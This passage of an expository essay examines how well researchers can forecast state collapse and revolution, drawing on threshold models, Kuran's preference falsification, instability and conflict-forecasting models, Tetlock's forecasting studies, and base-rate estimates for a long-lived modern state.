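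Researchers could do something similar for collapse by choosing a few journals, reading every issue from, say, 1950 to 2000, and recording each forecast that named a country and a deadline. They would have to decide what counted as a collapse before checking the outcomes. They would also need a large sample. If each forecast had a 3.3 per cent chance of coming true by luck, 100 of them would produce about three successes on average. The chance of getting six or more by luck would still be above 10 per cent, so six successes would be weak evidence of skill.

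Even without such a study, most of these predictions should be expected to fail, because few states end in any given decade. Suppose that a state has a 3.3 per cent chance of ending in a given decade, and that a remarkably skilled forecaster can pick out states with five times that risk. If the forecaster predicted that each of those states would end within the decade, about five out of six predictions would still be wrong. A high failure rate therefore shows that forecasters were much too confident, but they may still have known something about which states were at risk.

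A few correct predictions are weak evidence of skill. If thirty writers with no special knowledge each chose a different country and predicted its end within ten years, one of them would probably be right, and that prediction would be the one people remembered. To tell skill from luck, researchers have to collect probability forecasts before the outcomes are known, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock did with political experts from the 1980s onwards.

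## Why the timing of a collapse is hard to foresee

Amalrik and Collins both saw that the Soviet Union was fragile, but Amalrik expected it to break down by 1985, six years before it did, and Collins, on one reading, expected the end about two decades too late. The timing is hard to predict partly because a government often falls when many people stop obeying it at about the same time, each watching what the others do. A tiny difference in who is willing to act first can then determine whether mass disobedience starts.

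### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows in this way until all 100 have joined.

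If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

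where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when the two sides are equal.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. If the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six of the 100 people riot. If it is just above 12.2, nearly all of them do, even though the average threshold is the same.

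Granovetter's model applies to any choice that depends on how many others have made it. His examples include strikes and migration. Soldiers deciding whether to desert and families deciding whether to leave a failing town face a similar choice.

### Opposition that nobody could count

An observer could ask the people in Granovetter's square about their thresholds, but under a repressive government they would have good reason to lie. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), published about seven months before the Berlin Wall opened, bases a theory of revolution on this problem. Kuran, an economist, calls the lying "preference falsification". People who dislike the government support it in public because that is safer, although they feel some discomfort at hiding what they think. Joining the opposition becomes less dangerous as it grows, and a person's threshold is the size of opposition at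 which the discomfort outweighs the danger.

Kuran compares several imaginary countries that look equally calm from outside because everyone publicly supports the government. In one, people keep supporting it as long as they expect less than 20 per cent of the population to oppose it, counting influential people more heavily. If something raises that expectation above 20 per cent, the angriest people switch sides, which persuades the slightly less angry to follow, until everyone has joined the opposition. In another country the threshold is 50 per cent. In a third, no change in expectations could start a revolution.

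Kuran's first evidence is that well-informed people failed to foresee revolutions. In September 1977, a CIA study found the shah of Iran secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out in April.

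Kuran also has some evidence that Iranians had hidden their opposition. When the shah founded a new party four years before the revolution, most prominent Iranians hurried to join, and many said afterwards that they had resented it. But by then they had an obvious reason to say so, and Kuran points out that people exaggerate their early opposition once a revolution has succeeded.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the fall of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989. Czechoslovakia conducted opinion polls, but instructed researchers in its official bulletin not to show the results even to their friends. East Germany had one of the world's largest secret police forces, the Stasi. According to *Daniel Drezner, on the fall of the Berlin Wall* (2014), the Stasi had estimated that Leipzig had only a few hundred activists. On 9 October 1989 roughly 70,000 people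 marched there. No group had organised the gathering, according to Opp, Voss and Gern in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, and the authorities did not try to break it up. Germany reunified in October 1990, but in a 1989 survey of West Germans reproduced by the German Historical Institute, only 23 per cent thought that reunification was certain or probable in the foreseeable future.

### Observers who did see the weakness

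Some people have seen signs of trouble before a revolution. In December 1753 the English politician Lord Chesterfield wrote to his son that France had all the symptoms he had read about in countries heading for revolution, so Kuran went too far when he told Yascha Mounk in an interview that there was "not a shred of evidence" that anyone foresaw the French Revolution. Kuran cites an article on Romania's political crisis that Vladimir Tismaneanu published in the spring of 1989, months before the country's dictator fell. A scholar interviewed for the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Scholar Interviews* recalls that a few specialists sensed a new pluralism in eastern Europe while officials remained sceptical. The death records Todd studied also revealed distress without anyone having to admit to it.

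Fear therefore made it hard to know how many people would act, but some signs of weakness were still visible. Even so, these observers struggled to predict the date. Chesterfield wrote 36 years before the revolution. The Czech dissident Václav Havel understood hidden opposition well, and in the 1970s had written about a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan only to avoid trouble. Yet when the police arrested him on 27 October 1989, he did not know whether he would be in prison for two days or two years. On 10 December he thought it out of the question that the existing parliament would elect him president, but 19 days later it elected him unanimously. He described this to the US Congress in a speech reprinted in *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991*.

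A more serious weakness is that Kuran deliberately studied only revolutions that had surprised people, so his cases cannot show how often revolutions come as a surprise. His theory is also hard to test on a country that is quiet now, because a government may appear to have full support whether it is popular, hated but secure, or about to fall. In 1989 he repeated another economist's remark that regimes as inefficient as Albania's and North Korea's can survive indefinitely if their leaders stay united. Albania's communists lost power within three years, while North Korea's are still in charge.

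### A holiday in Petrograd

Early in 1917 Lenin, in exile in Switzerland, said in a speech that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. It began within weeks, on 23 February by the Russian calendar. Kuran lists four things that happened to bring people onto the streets of Petrograd, the capital: residents were queuing because of rumours that food was short, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. The tsar's wife wrote that the protesters would probably have stayed at home if the weather had been very cold. New recruits, who had replaced experienced regiments sent to the front, refused to hold back the crowds, and the tsar abdicated a week later.

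The war had made the regime fragile and also contributed to the food rumours and the shortage of reliable troops. But a trigger can come at any time, however fragile the state is, and nobody could have predicted from the army's condition that a lockout would coincide with a holiday and tolerable weather.

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how fragile a state was could not date its collapse precisely. Suppose a state is so weak that the next serious shock will destroy it, and such shocks come at random, once every ten years on average. The state has a one in ten chance of falling within about a year, an even chance of falling within seven, and a one in ten chance of lasting more than 23. To be right eight times in ten, the forecaster would need a window of about 22 years. Someone who knew only that states last 220 years on average would need a window of more than 480 years.

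### Revolutions that spread

When a state collapses can also depend on its neighbours. In June 1989 Polish voters overwhelmingly rejected the communists. Mass protests followed in East Germany in October, in Czechoslovakia in November and in Romania in December. Kuran argued that success in one country encouraged protesters in the next, and that each revolution took less time than the one before. To predict when Czechoslovakia's government would fall, someone who knew every Czech citizen's threshold for joining a protest would still have needed to predict what would happen in the East German city of Leipzig.

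After the first government falls, forecasters have good reason to raise their risk estimates for similar countries nearby, but they still find it hard to tell which will follow. Kuran's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (Project Syndicate, 2011) describes how a Tunisian vegetable seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, started protests across the Arab world by setting himself on fire. Rulers fell in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, while those of Algeria, Jordan and Morocco kept power that year.

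Kuran predicted in 1991 that revolutions would keep surprising the world, and he defended the prediction in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). The Arab uprisings fit this prediction, but it is easy to fulfil because it does not specify a country or date.

### Warnings that change the outcome

People can also react to a forecast by preventing the predicted event, which makes the forecast self-defeating, or by helping to bring it about, which makes it self-fulfilling. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Large predictions in history* (2013), gives self-defeating predictions as one reason large-scale predictions fail.

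In March 1831 the politician Thomas Macaulay urged Britain's Parliament to extend the vote or risk revolution. Parliament did so in 1832, and no revolution came. The reform may have prevented the revolution he warned of, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Historians cannot know whether a revolution would have happened without the reform.

In Iran, reform seems to have weakened the government. To pre-empt criticism from the US president, Jimmy Carter, over human rights, the shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts. Kuran argues that this helped Iranians discover how many others shared their anger. In 1856, Alexis de Tocqueville had drawn the same lesson from French history, writing that "the most perilous moment for a bad government" comes when it starts to reform. So even a forecaster who correctly expects a frightened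 government to make concessions may not know whether they will save it.

Forecasters can sometimes allow for such reactions. In a hypothetical country, the risk of revolution is 50 per cent if nobody gives a warning, and publishing a forecast of a given percentage cuts the risk by that percentage. A forecast of 50 per cent halves the risk to 25 per cent, so it is too high. A forecast of 33 per cent cuts the risk by a third, to 33 per cent, so it is correct. But the forecaster has to know beforehand how strongly people will react.

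Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with because either of two opposite forecasts can come true if people believe it. In Kuran's country with a dividing line of 20 per cent, either everybody rebels or nobody does, depending on which of the two everyone expects. A forecaster who knows all the thresholds still cannot tell which outcome people will expect.

Something like this happened in Iran, according to the sociologist Charles Kurzman (2004). Iranians joined protests when they expected others to, so the expectation of a revolution helped produce one. Opp reports, based on surveys from 1990, that East German protesters had also overestimated their chance of success. Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, considers the survey data inadequate. One reason for caution is that the researchers surveyed the protesters after they had won, when people tend to remember having been more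 confident than they were.

### What better data could and could not reveal

Some of this uncertainty comes from missing information. Anonymous surveys could uncover part of the hidden opposition, and better records of debt, desertion or slow recovery from shocks could give a clearer picture of how fragile a state is. Even so, the measurements might have to be unrealistically precise. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, about 4 per cent of people act if the standard deviation is 12.0, but nearly everyone does if it is 12.5. Even if everyone answered honestly, a poll of 1,200 people would estimate the standard deviation with a margin of error of about 0.5, so it could not reliably distinguish these two populations.

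Chance would affect the outcome even if a forecaster had measured the threshold of everyone in a city. Granovetter imagined a random crowd of 100 people from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that the crowd includes nobody willing to start a riot, and a further 14 per cent chance that it includes exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent to follow. About half of such crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, while others would produce a large riot. Someone who knew exactly who would be in the crowd could in principle predict the result, but nobody could know that years ahead.

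In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004), Kurzman found that confusion dominated people's experience of the Iranian Revolution, and that their guesses about one another changed quickly in ways that neither they nor outside observers could predict. In Kuran's theory, people know their thresholds but conceal them. If Kurzman is right, many Iranians did not know what they would do until the day came, so even honest answers a year earlier would have predicted their actions poorly.

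The opening of archives after 1989 is a modest test of how much extra information helps. An eyewitness to the revolutions judged in The New York Review of Books that historians had since learned a great deal about political leaders' decisions but little about why the crowds came out.

### Do collapses follow a cycle?

Some scholars think the timing is more regular than this. The fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued that a dynasty usually lasts about three generations, or 120 years, because the solidarity that brought it to power fades. In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Turchin and Sergey Nefedov used structural-demographic theory to describe cycles of roughly two to three centuries in England, France, Russia and ancient Rome. On this view, a forecaster who knows when the last crisis ended can estimate when the next is due.

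The idea is reasonable, because population growth, debt and competition for elite jobs build up slowly and do not depend on who happens to be in a square. They could bring many people close to their thresholds at once, so almost any trigger would be enough. Turchin's forecast of unrest in the 2010s is the best evidence that such pressures can help predict unrest a decade ahead.

But a cycle of two to three centuries is too irregular to predict a collapse within a narrow window. If every length between 200 and 300 years is equally likely, a forecaster needs a window of 80 years to be right eight times in ten. For a 30-year window to be right as often, the standard deviation of the cycle's length would have to be only about 12 years. The lifespans of the states in Arbesman's list do not suggest such regularity, since they range from 30 to 1,000 years. Lifespans could vary widely even if the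 cycle were regular, because many states survive a crisis and last into another cycle, but the cycle would then predict dangerous periods rather than collapses.

Even on assumptions that favour the theory, it improves forecasts only to a limited extent. Suppose that crises come every 200 to 300 years and that states end only in these crises, after 300 years on average. About five in six crises would then be fatal. At the start of the century in which a crisis was due, a state would have roughly an 8 per cent chance of ending in any given decade of that century, compared with 3.3 per cent for a state with the same average lifespan and a constant risk. A forecaster who then named one of those decades would still be wrong more than nine times in ten.

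## Scored forecasts of state failure and conflict

Researchers have scored complete sets of forecasts about civil wars, regime changes and battle deaths to avoid judging forecasters by their most famous predictions. They have hardly ever scored forecasts of collapse, which is too rare to score over a few years. The best forecasters and models show skill at identifying countries at risk, but much less at predicting when trouble will start.

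### Four facts about a country

The best-known statistical model comes from the Political Instability Task Force. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to predict which stable countries would become unstable two years later. They defined instability as any crisis in the Task Force's data, such as a civil war or an adverse regime change, which gave 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. The definition is broad enough to include the conflict in Northern Ireland, listed as an ethnic war in the United Kingdom, and France's change of regime in 1958.

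The researchers borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare diseases. For each country that became unstable, they picked three countries at random from the same region that had stayed stable at the time. They then compared all four as they had been two years before the trouble began. They expected to need a complicated model, but none of the alternatives they tried predicted better than one with four variables:

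- the type of regime
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority

Regime type was the strongest predictor. The countries most at risk had competitive elections but weak democratic institutions, and hostile blocs that treated politics as winner-take-all, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s. Other things being equal, their odds of instability were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy. Infant mortality, which had alerted Todd to the Soviet Union's troubles, also helped predict instability. Inequality, ethnic diversity, oil exports and public debt added nothing significant once the model included the four variables, although debt is part of Turchin's stress indicator.

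The model correctly classified about 80 per cent of the countries that became unstable and 82 per cent of those that did not. Goldstone and colleagues also tested how it would have worked for an analyst using it from 1994 onwards. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they fitted the model to earlier data, ranked the world's stable countries by risk two years ahead, and treated the top fifth as warnings.

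| | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model caught 18 of the 21 onsets, but only about one warning in 14 was right.

The test was not quite a real forecast, because the researchers ran it years later and 17 of the 21 onsets were already in the data they had used to choose the variables. They added the other four onsets afterwards. The model had placed three of those four countries in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are very few.

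### Why most warnings are wrong

Most of the warnings were false because instability is rare, a problem that also limits early-warning signals. The share of warnings that come true is

bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

where b is the base rate, h is the share of onsets that the model catches, and f is the share of stable countries that receive a false alarm. Suppose that 2 per cent of countries become unstable each year, and that a model catches 80 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 countries, 20 will become unstable and the model will catch 16. It will also give 196 false alarms among the 980 that stay stable. Only 16 of the 212 warnings, or about 7.5 per cent, will come true. For half of them to come true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6 per cent.

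"Eighty per cent accuracy" is therefore a misleading way to describe such a model. Someone who predicted that no country would ever become unstable would be right 98 per cent of the time. The warnings would still help a government decide where to send more diplomats, because a country with a warning has a 7.5 per cent chance of instability, compared with 0.5 per cent for a country without one.

Some of the countries counted as false alarms also become unstable later. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the highest-risk tenth become unstable within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten. The imagined analyst's results are consistent with this: the top tenth had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11 per cent a year, which compounds to about 45 per cent over five years. A forecaster using this model would have a good list of fragile countries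 but would not know in which year any of them would become unstable.

The chance of a collapse is lower still. In the Task Force's data up to 2018, near-total collapses of central authority were about a quarter as common as crises of all kinds. If the same proportion held for countries that received warnings, only about 2 per cent of warnings would be followed by such a collapse in the predicted year.

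Forecasters can give probabilities instead of simple warnings. They are well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 7.5 per cent chance happen 7.5 per cent of the time. But calibration is not enough, because a forecaster who gave every country a 2 per cent chance each year would be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which countries to watch. The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling risky cases from safe ones. It is the average of

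(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. In the example with 1,000 countries, giving every country 2 per cent scores 0.0196. Giving 7.5 per cent to the countries with warnings and 0.5 per cent to the others scores 0.0188, an improvement of only 4 per cent. When events are this rare, even a useful model can look hardly better than the base rate.

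### The same model in later years

A statistical model can stay accurate only if the causes of instability stay much the same. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested the Task Force model over a longer period and found that its predictive power varied considerably. It was highest in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and relatively low in more recent years.

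Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 did not fully explain the decline. The uprisings were a plausible cause because they happened in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracies as the safest kind of regime. But models of armed conflict and of nonviolent uprisings had similar problems. The researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

That is probably right, but the model may also have looked better in 1995–2004 than it was. Its designers had seen most of the onsets from those years when they chose the variables, and 21 onsets are too few to measure accuracy precisely. A model with a true hit rate of 70 per cent would still identify at least 18 of 21 onsets about 9 per cent of the time.

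### Deaths in war, month by month

Researchers in Oslo and Uppsala run VIEWS, a public early-warning system that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. They have also held competitions in which other teams had to submit forecasts before the fighting took place. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* describes one in which teams forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths across Africa between October 2020 and March 2021.

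Every team's country forecasts beat the organisers' benchmark model. But a forecast of no change anywhere beat all the teams on one of the main measures, which rewarded predicting the direction of a change as well as its size. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 and soon killed more than 1,300 people in a single month. The country forecasts were least accurate in February 2021, when the fighting there escalated sharply. The organisers found that the models were generally better at predicting increases in deaths than decreases.

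In the next competition, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025), teams from 13 research institutions submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 that gave a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. A single forecast of ten deaths next month can leave out a small chance of a thousand, which an aid agency would want to know about.

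The teams' models were compared with a very simple benchmark called Conflictology, which takes a place's monthly death tolls over the latest 12 months with data and treats each as equally likely in every future month. According to PRIO, Conflictology led both the country and local rankings as of February 2025, ahead of all the teams' models.

A team in Munich built one of the models that ranked closest to it in the local ranking. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the squares have any recorded conflict deaths in an average month. The team's models first estimate the chance of any deaths in a square, then how many there might be.

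The team also tested its models on six earlier years, using only data from before each year began. The table gives the average error for its main model and two benchmarks, and lower figures are better. If a forecaster gives a single number, the error is how far that number is from the true death toll.

| Year | Main model | Conflictology | Forecast of no deaths anywhere | Model's improvement on the no-deaths forecast |
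|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.115 | 12% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 11% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.142 | 1.138 | 1% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.524 | 0.224 | 4% |

The model beat Conflictology in all six years of tests on past data, but it was behind Conflictology in the live competition in February 2025. This is a good reason to trust live forecasts more than tests on past data. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models later ranked first among all contributions at the local level, but that ranking does not show whether they overtook the benchmark.

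The model's advantage over a forecast of no deaths almost vanished in 2021 and 2022, when the average death toll was about eight times as high as in the three years before. The scoring partly explains this, because a few squares with enormous death tolls dominate the average in a bad year, and most squares are peaceful whatever anyone predicts. When the team simulated better and worse forecasts, it found that small differences in score probably reflected sizeable differences in quality.

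Forecasts that assume nothing will change can also be badly wrong. Another benchmark, based on each square's last known death toll, had an average error of 9.75 in 2023, about 45 times the model's. Those tolls were from October 2022, so the benchmark probably carried forward deaths from some of the heaviest fighting of the Tigray war, which a peace agreement ended the next month.

### Old wars and new ones

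Recent violence is usually the most useful predictor of further violence, so the Munich team's models give the highest risks to places in or near an existing conflict. The team found that the models predict where people will die better than when. In one grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the main model gave a more than 99 per cent chance that nobody would die in the fighting, but a significant number of people were killed.

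The usual ways of scoring forecasts give modellers little reason to predict new wars. Suppose a peaceful district has a 2 per cent chance of fighting next month, and the fighting would kill 100 people. The expected number of deaths is two and the most likely number is zero, and neither looks like a warning. A forecast that gives the probability of each possible death toll would show the danger, but would still put the chance of peace at 98 per cent. Rankings that average scores over all places mostly reward teams for predicting the course of wars that have already begun.

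The Canadian defence department launched another competition in 2024, for explanations as well as forecasts. It was still under way in February 2026, according to PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026).

### How far ahead people can see

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics for a living. They typically estimated how likely something was to stay the same, increase or decrease. On average the experts did little better than someone who gave each outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were also badly calibrated, since events they called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

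Some people forecast much better over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament in which most questions resolved within a year. Tetlock's team won, partly by identifying the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, and having them work together. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were about as accurate as the other volunteers looking 100 days ahead. That 200-day advantage is small compared with the decades of uncertainty about when a state will end.

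In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published a rare test of long-range forecasts. Experts had estimated in 1988 and 1997 the chances of various events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which states' borders would change. Border changes include secessions and break-ups, so these are the closest that any scored long-range forecasts come to predicting the end of a state. This difference in results may be because a nuclear programme takes years of visible work, while a state can break up during one political crisis.

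Statistical models show a similar contrast between slow and fast changes. The Task Force model was still about 75 per cent accurate when its designers used data from four years before onset instead of two, because regime type and infant mortality usually change slowly. Forecasts of the course of a particular war lose their value much sooner. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) forecasts six months ahead by matching recent patterns of violence with past ones, and treats twelve months as probably too long for reliable forecasts of this kind.

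Researchers have recently begun entering language models in these contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on a test made up of questions whose answers are not yet known. Epoch AI lists ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, among the sources of the questions. But the overall score also covers subjects such as economics and share prices, so it does not show how well these systems forecast conflict.

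Tests on conflict alone have covered few countries. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked GPT-4, by then an old model, whether violence in five countries would rise, fall or stay the same in a given month. Without access to recent news, it was right 75 per cent of the time for Sudan but only 17 per cent for Somalia, and it would have got the same scores for Sudan by giving the same answer every month. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) has a harder test of 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Deaths rose sharply in 21 per cent of them, so a forecaster who always predicted no escalation would be right 79 per cent of the time. All five countries already had armed conflicts, so even a very good result would not show that a model can foresee a new war.

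### Catastrophes by 2100

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how likely it was that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance at 9 per cent and the median expert at 20 per cent. For human extinction by 2100, the figures were 1 and 6 per cent. A catastrophe on that scale would probably bring down many states, but states can also collapse without one, so these figures do not measure the risk to any particular country.

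By 2025 the institute could score several dozen of the tournament's short-term questions, on subjects such as AI progress and climate technology. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, though both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The more accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks, so the results do not show whether 9 or 20 per cent is the better estimate.

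The main questions, on catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, are still unresolved, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. The institute therefore rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's answers. This encourages careful thought but measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Waiting until 2100 will not settle the disagreement about catastrophe either, because there will be only one outcome to score. The superforecasters put the chance of no catastrophe at 91 per cent, and the experts put it at 80 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability only about 1.14 times as high as the experts did, which is very weak evidence that the superforecasters were right.

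## What the record implies for forecasts about present societies

People who ask about collapse usually want to know how likely their own country is to collapse in their lifetime or their children's. The record of past states can provide a starting estimate, but it depends heavily on which states the forecaster includes and how many of their endings count as collapses.

### A forecast for a 250-year-old state

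Consider a state that is 250 years old, about the age of the United States. How likely is it to suffer a severe collapse in the next 50 years? A forecaster can begin with the chance that it will end in any way at all. If its yearly risk is constant and states last 326 years on average, as Kemp calculates from mostly premodern cases, the chance is

1 − exp(−50/326) = 14%

If the risk instead doubles over a state's first two centuries and then levels off, an average lifespan of 300 years gives about 18 per cent.

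Choosing a narrower reference class changes the estimate more. Kemp's mega-empires lasted only 155 years on average, which gives a probability of 28 per cent. The United States is large enough to belong with them. But most of those empires sent orders by horse or ship, and if slow communication made them fragile, a forecast based on them would overstate the danger to a large modern state.

The estimate from the modern record depends on the period chosen. Kemp counts 50 state deaths between 1816 and 2003. If about 90 states existed at a time, on average, that is one death for every 340 state-years, or a 14 per cent chance that a state dies within 50 years, which is almost the same as the premodern figure. For the period since 1945 alone, the chance is only 4.5 per cent, even counting voluntary unions and break-ups.

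The next step is to multiply by the share of endings that were severe collapses. Nobody has measured that share, but most endings were not severe collapses, so the table uses three assumed values, none above half.

| Reference class | Chance of ending within 50 years | If 10% of endings are severe | If 25% are severe | If 50% are severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States in general, constant risk | 14% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 7% |
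| States over 200 years old, if risk rises with age | 18% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 9% |
| Mega-empires | 28% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 14% |
| Recognised states, 1816–2003 | 14% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 7% |
| Recognised states, 1946–2025 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The highest figure is about thirty times the lowest, although the choice behind each row is defensible. All the figures exclude collapses in which the state still existed in law, as Somalia did after 1991. Central authority has collapsed in about 0.5 per cent of countries a year since 1955, but mostly in poor or newly independent ones, so that rate is probably too high for a rich state with old institutions.

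A reasonable starting estimate is about 3 per cent, which comes from assuming that a quarter of endings are severe and giving equal weight to the second row and the last. Starting at 1 or 7 per cent would also be reasonable, but starting at 30 per cent would require unusual assumptions.

### Adjusting for present evidence

The starting figure ignores everything about the state except its age. Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction for present evidence:

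new odds = old odds × P(evidence if collapse is coming) / P(evidence if it is not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more common a sign is before collapses than at other times.

Rising inequality is one possible warning sign of collapse. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's essay based on a day spent with Kemp, reports that signs of growing inequality came before decline or collapse in almost every case Kemp studied. Archaeologists can see inequality in the sizes of houses, the goods in graves and the number of monuments. Kemp thinks several warning signs from past collapses are present today, including the rise of oligarchy and diminishing returns on resource extraction.

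Suppose inequality rises before 90 per cent of collapses. If it also rises in 60 per cent of periods not followed by a collapse, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the forecast probability of collapse goes up from 3 to 4.4 per cent. If it rises in only 30 per cent of those periods, the probability goes up to 8.5 per cent. If it rises in 90 per cent of them, the probability stays at 3 per cent. Kemp does not give the rate at which inequality rises without a collapse following, so the forecaster has to assume one.

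Two of Kemp's own cases suggest that rising inequality should change a forecast only modestly. At Çatalhöyük, a very early town in what is now Turkey, houses stayed much the same size for about a thousand years and then began to differ. Inequality doubled over three centuries, and people abandoned the town a few centuries after that. The rise in inequality was a real warning sign, but no one could have used it to predict that the end would come within a particular 50 years. At Teotihuacan, near present-day Mexico City, a priestly class built a great pyramid around 200 CE and began a period of ritual killing. The inhabitants later destroyed the temple and spent the city's wealth on renewal. Inequality eventually returned and the city burned, but a forecaster who had predicted collapse at the first sign would have been wrong.

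These cases support a likelihood ratio closer to 1.5 than to 3, which raises the forecast from 3 to about 4 per cent. The forecaster should make this adjustment only once, because inequality, oligarchy and the erosion of democracy tend to occur together and are largely the same evidence. Treating them as three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the forecast to about 45 per cent. Likewise, a forecaster who has used the row for older states has already accounted for the state's age and should not raise the figure for it again.

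### Does the past apply to an industrial world?

Kemp argues that the record of past collapses applies to present societies, because "the modern world is simply an intensification of the past". He defines collapse as a loss of hierarchy, dense population and captured energy, and present societies have far more of all three to lose. An ice-age hunter-gatherer in Europe used about 4,000 calories of energy a day, counting fuel as well as food, while the average European now uses about 230,000. Three grasses, wheat, rice and maize, still supply about two thirds of the world's food energy. More than half of the world's people now live in cities, which past collapses hit harder than the countryside. Kemp adds that the psychology behind war and the pursuit of status has not changed.

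He also thinks the choice of cases matters. Four of the five societies he lists from Diamond's *Collapse* were small and isolated, and three were islands. He considers the trading kingdoms of the late Bronze Age a better comparison with the present.

Stephen Harold Riggins, an emeritus professor at Memorial University of Newfoundland, reviewed Kemp's book in *Peace Magazine* in 2026 and found its section on the future the weakest. He suggests that past collapses may not be a guide to the future, and says that Kemp contradicts his own claim that the modern world is only an intensification of the past. Kemp does argue that a future collapse could be far worse than earlier ones and perhaps permanent, which implies that the modern world differs from the past in an important way.

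Kemp's comparison is good evidence that modern states can collapse, but it does not show that they do so at the ancient rate. No premodern state used nearly as much energy as modern states do, so applying the premodern record to the present means extrapolating well beyond the data. Industrial wealth could raise or lower the rate. A country with a failed harvest can now buy grain from another continent, which would have saved many ancient governments. But a solar storm, which would have done a Roman farmer no harm, could now disable electricity grids and stop a city's water supply.

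*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, including Kemp, 2025) explains this difference by separating a hazard from a society's vulnerability to it. The paper describes earlier research which found that human activity has grown in scale and become more connected and less diverse. Under those conditions, stress can build up slowly and then release suddenly, several stresses can strike at once, or a failure in one system can spread to others. Connection therefore exposes a country to shocks that begin elsewhere, even though it helps the country through local ones.

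In *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, David Manheim, who studies global risks, argues that ancient collapse rates should serve as a lower bound, not as a strong starting estimate, because the records are incomplete and conquest hides collapses. Many conquered states may have been about to fall apart anyway. Today there is no separate civilisation to take over a failing one.

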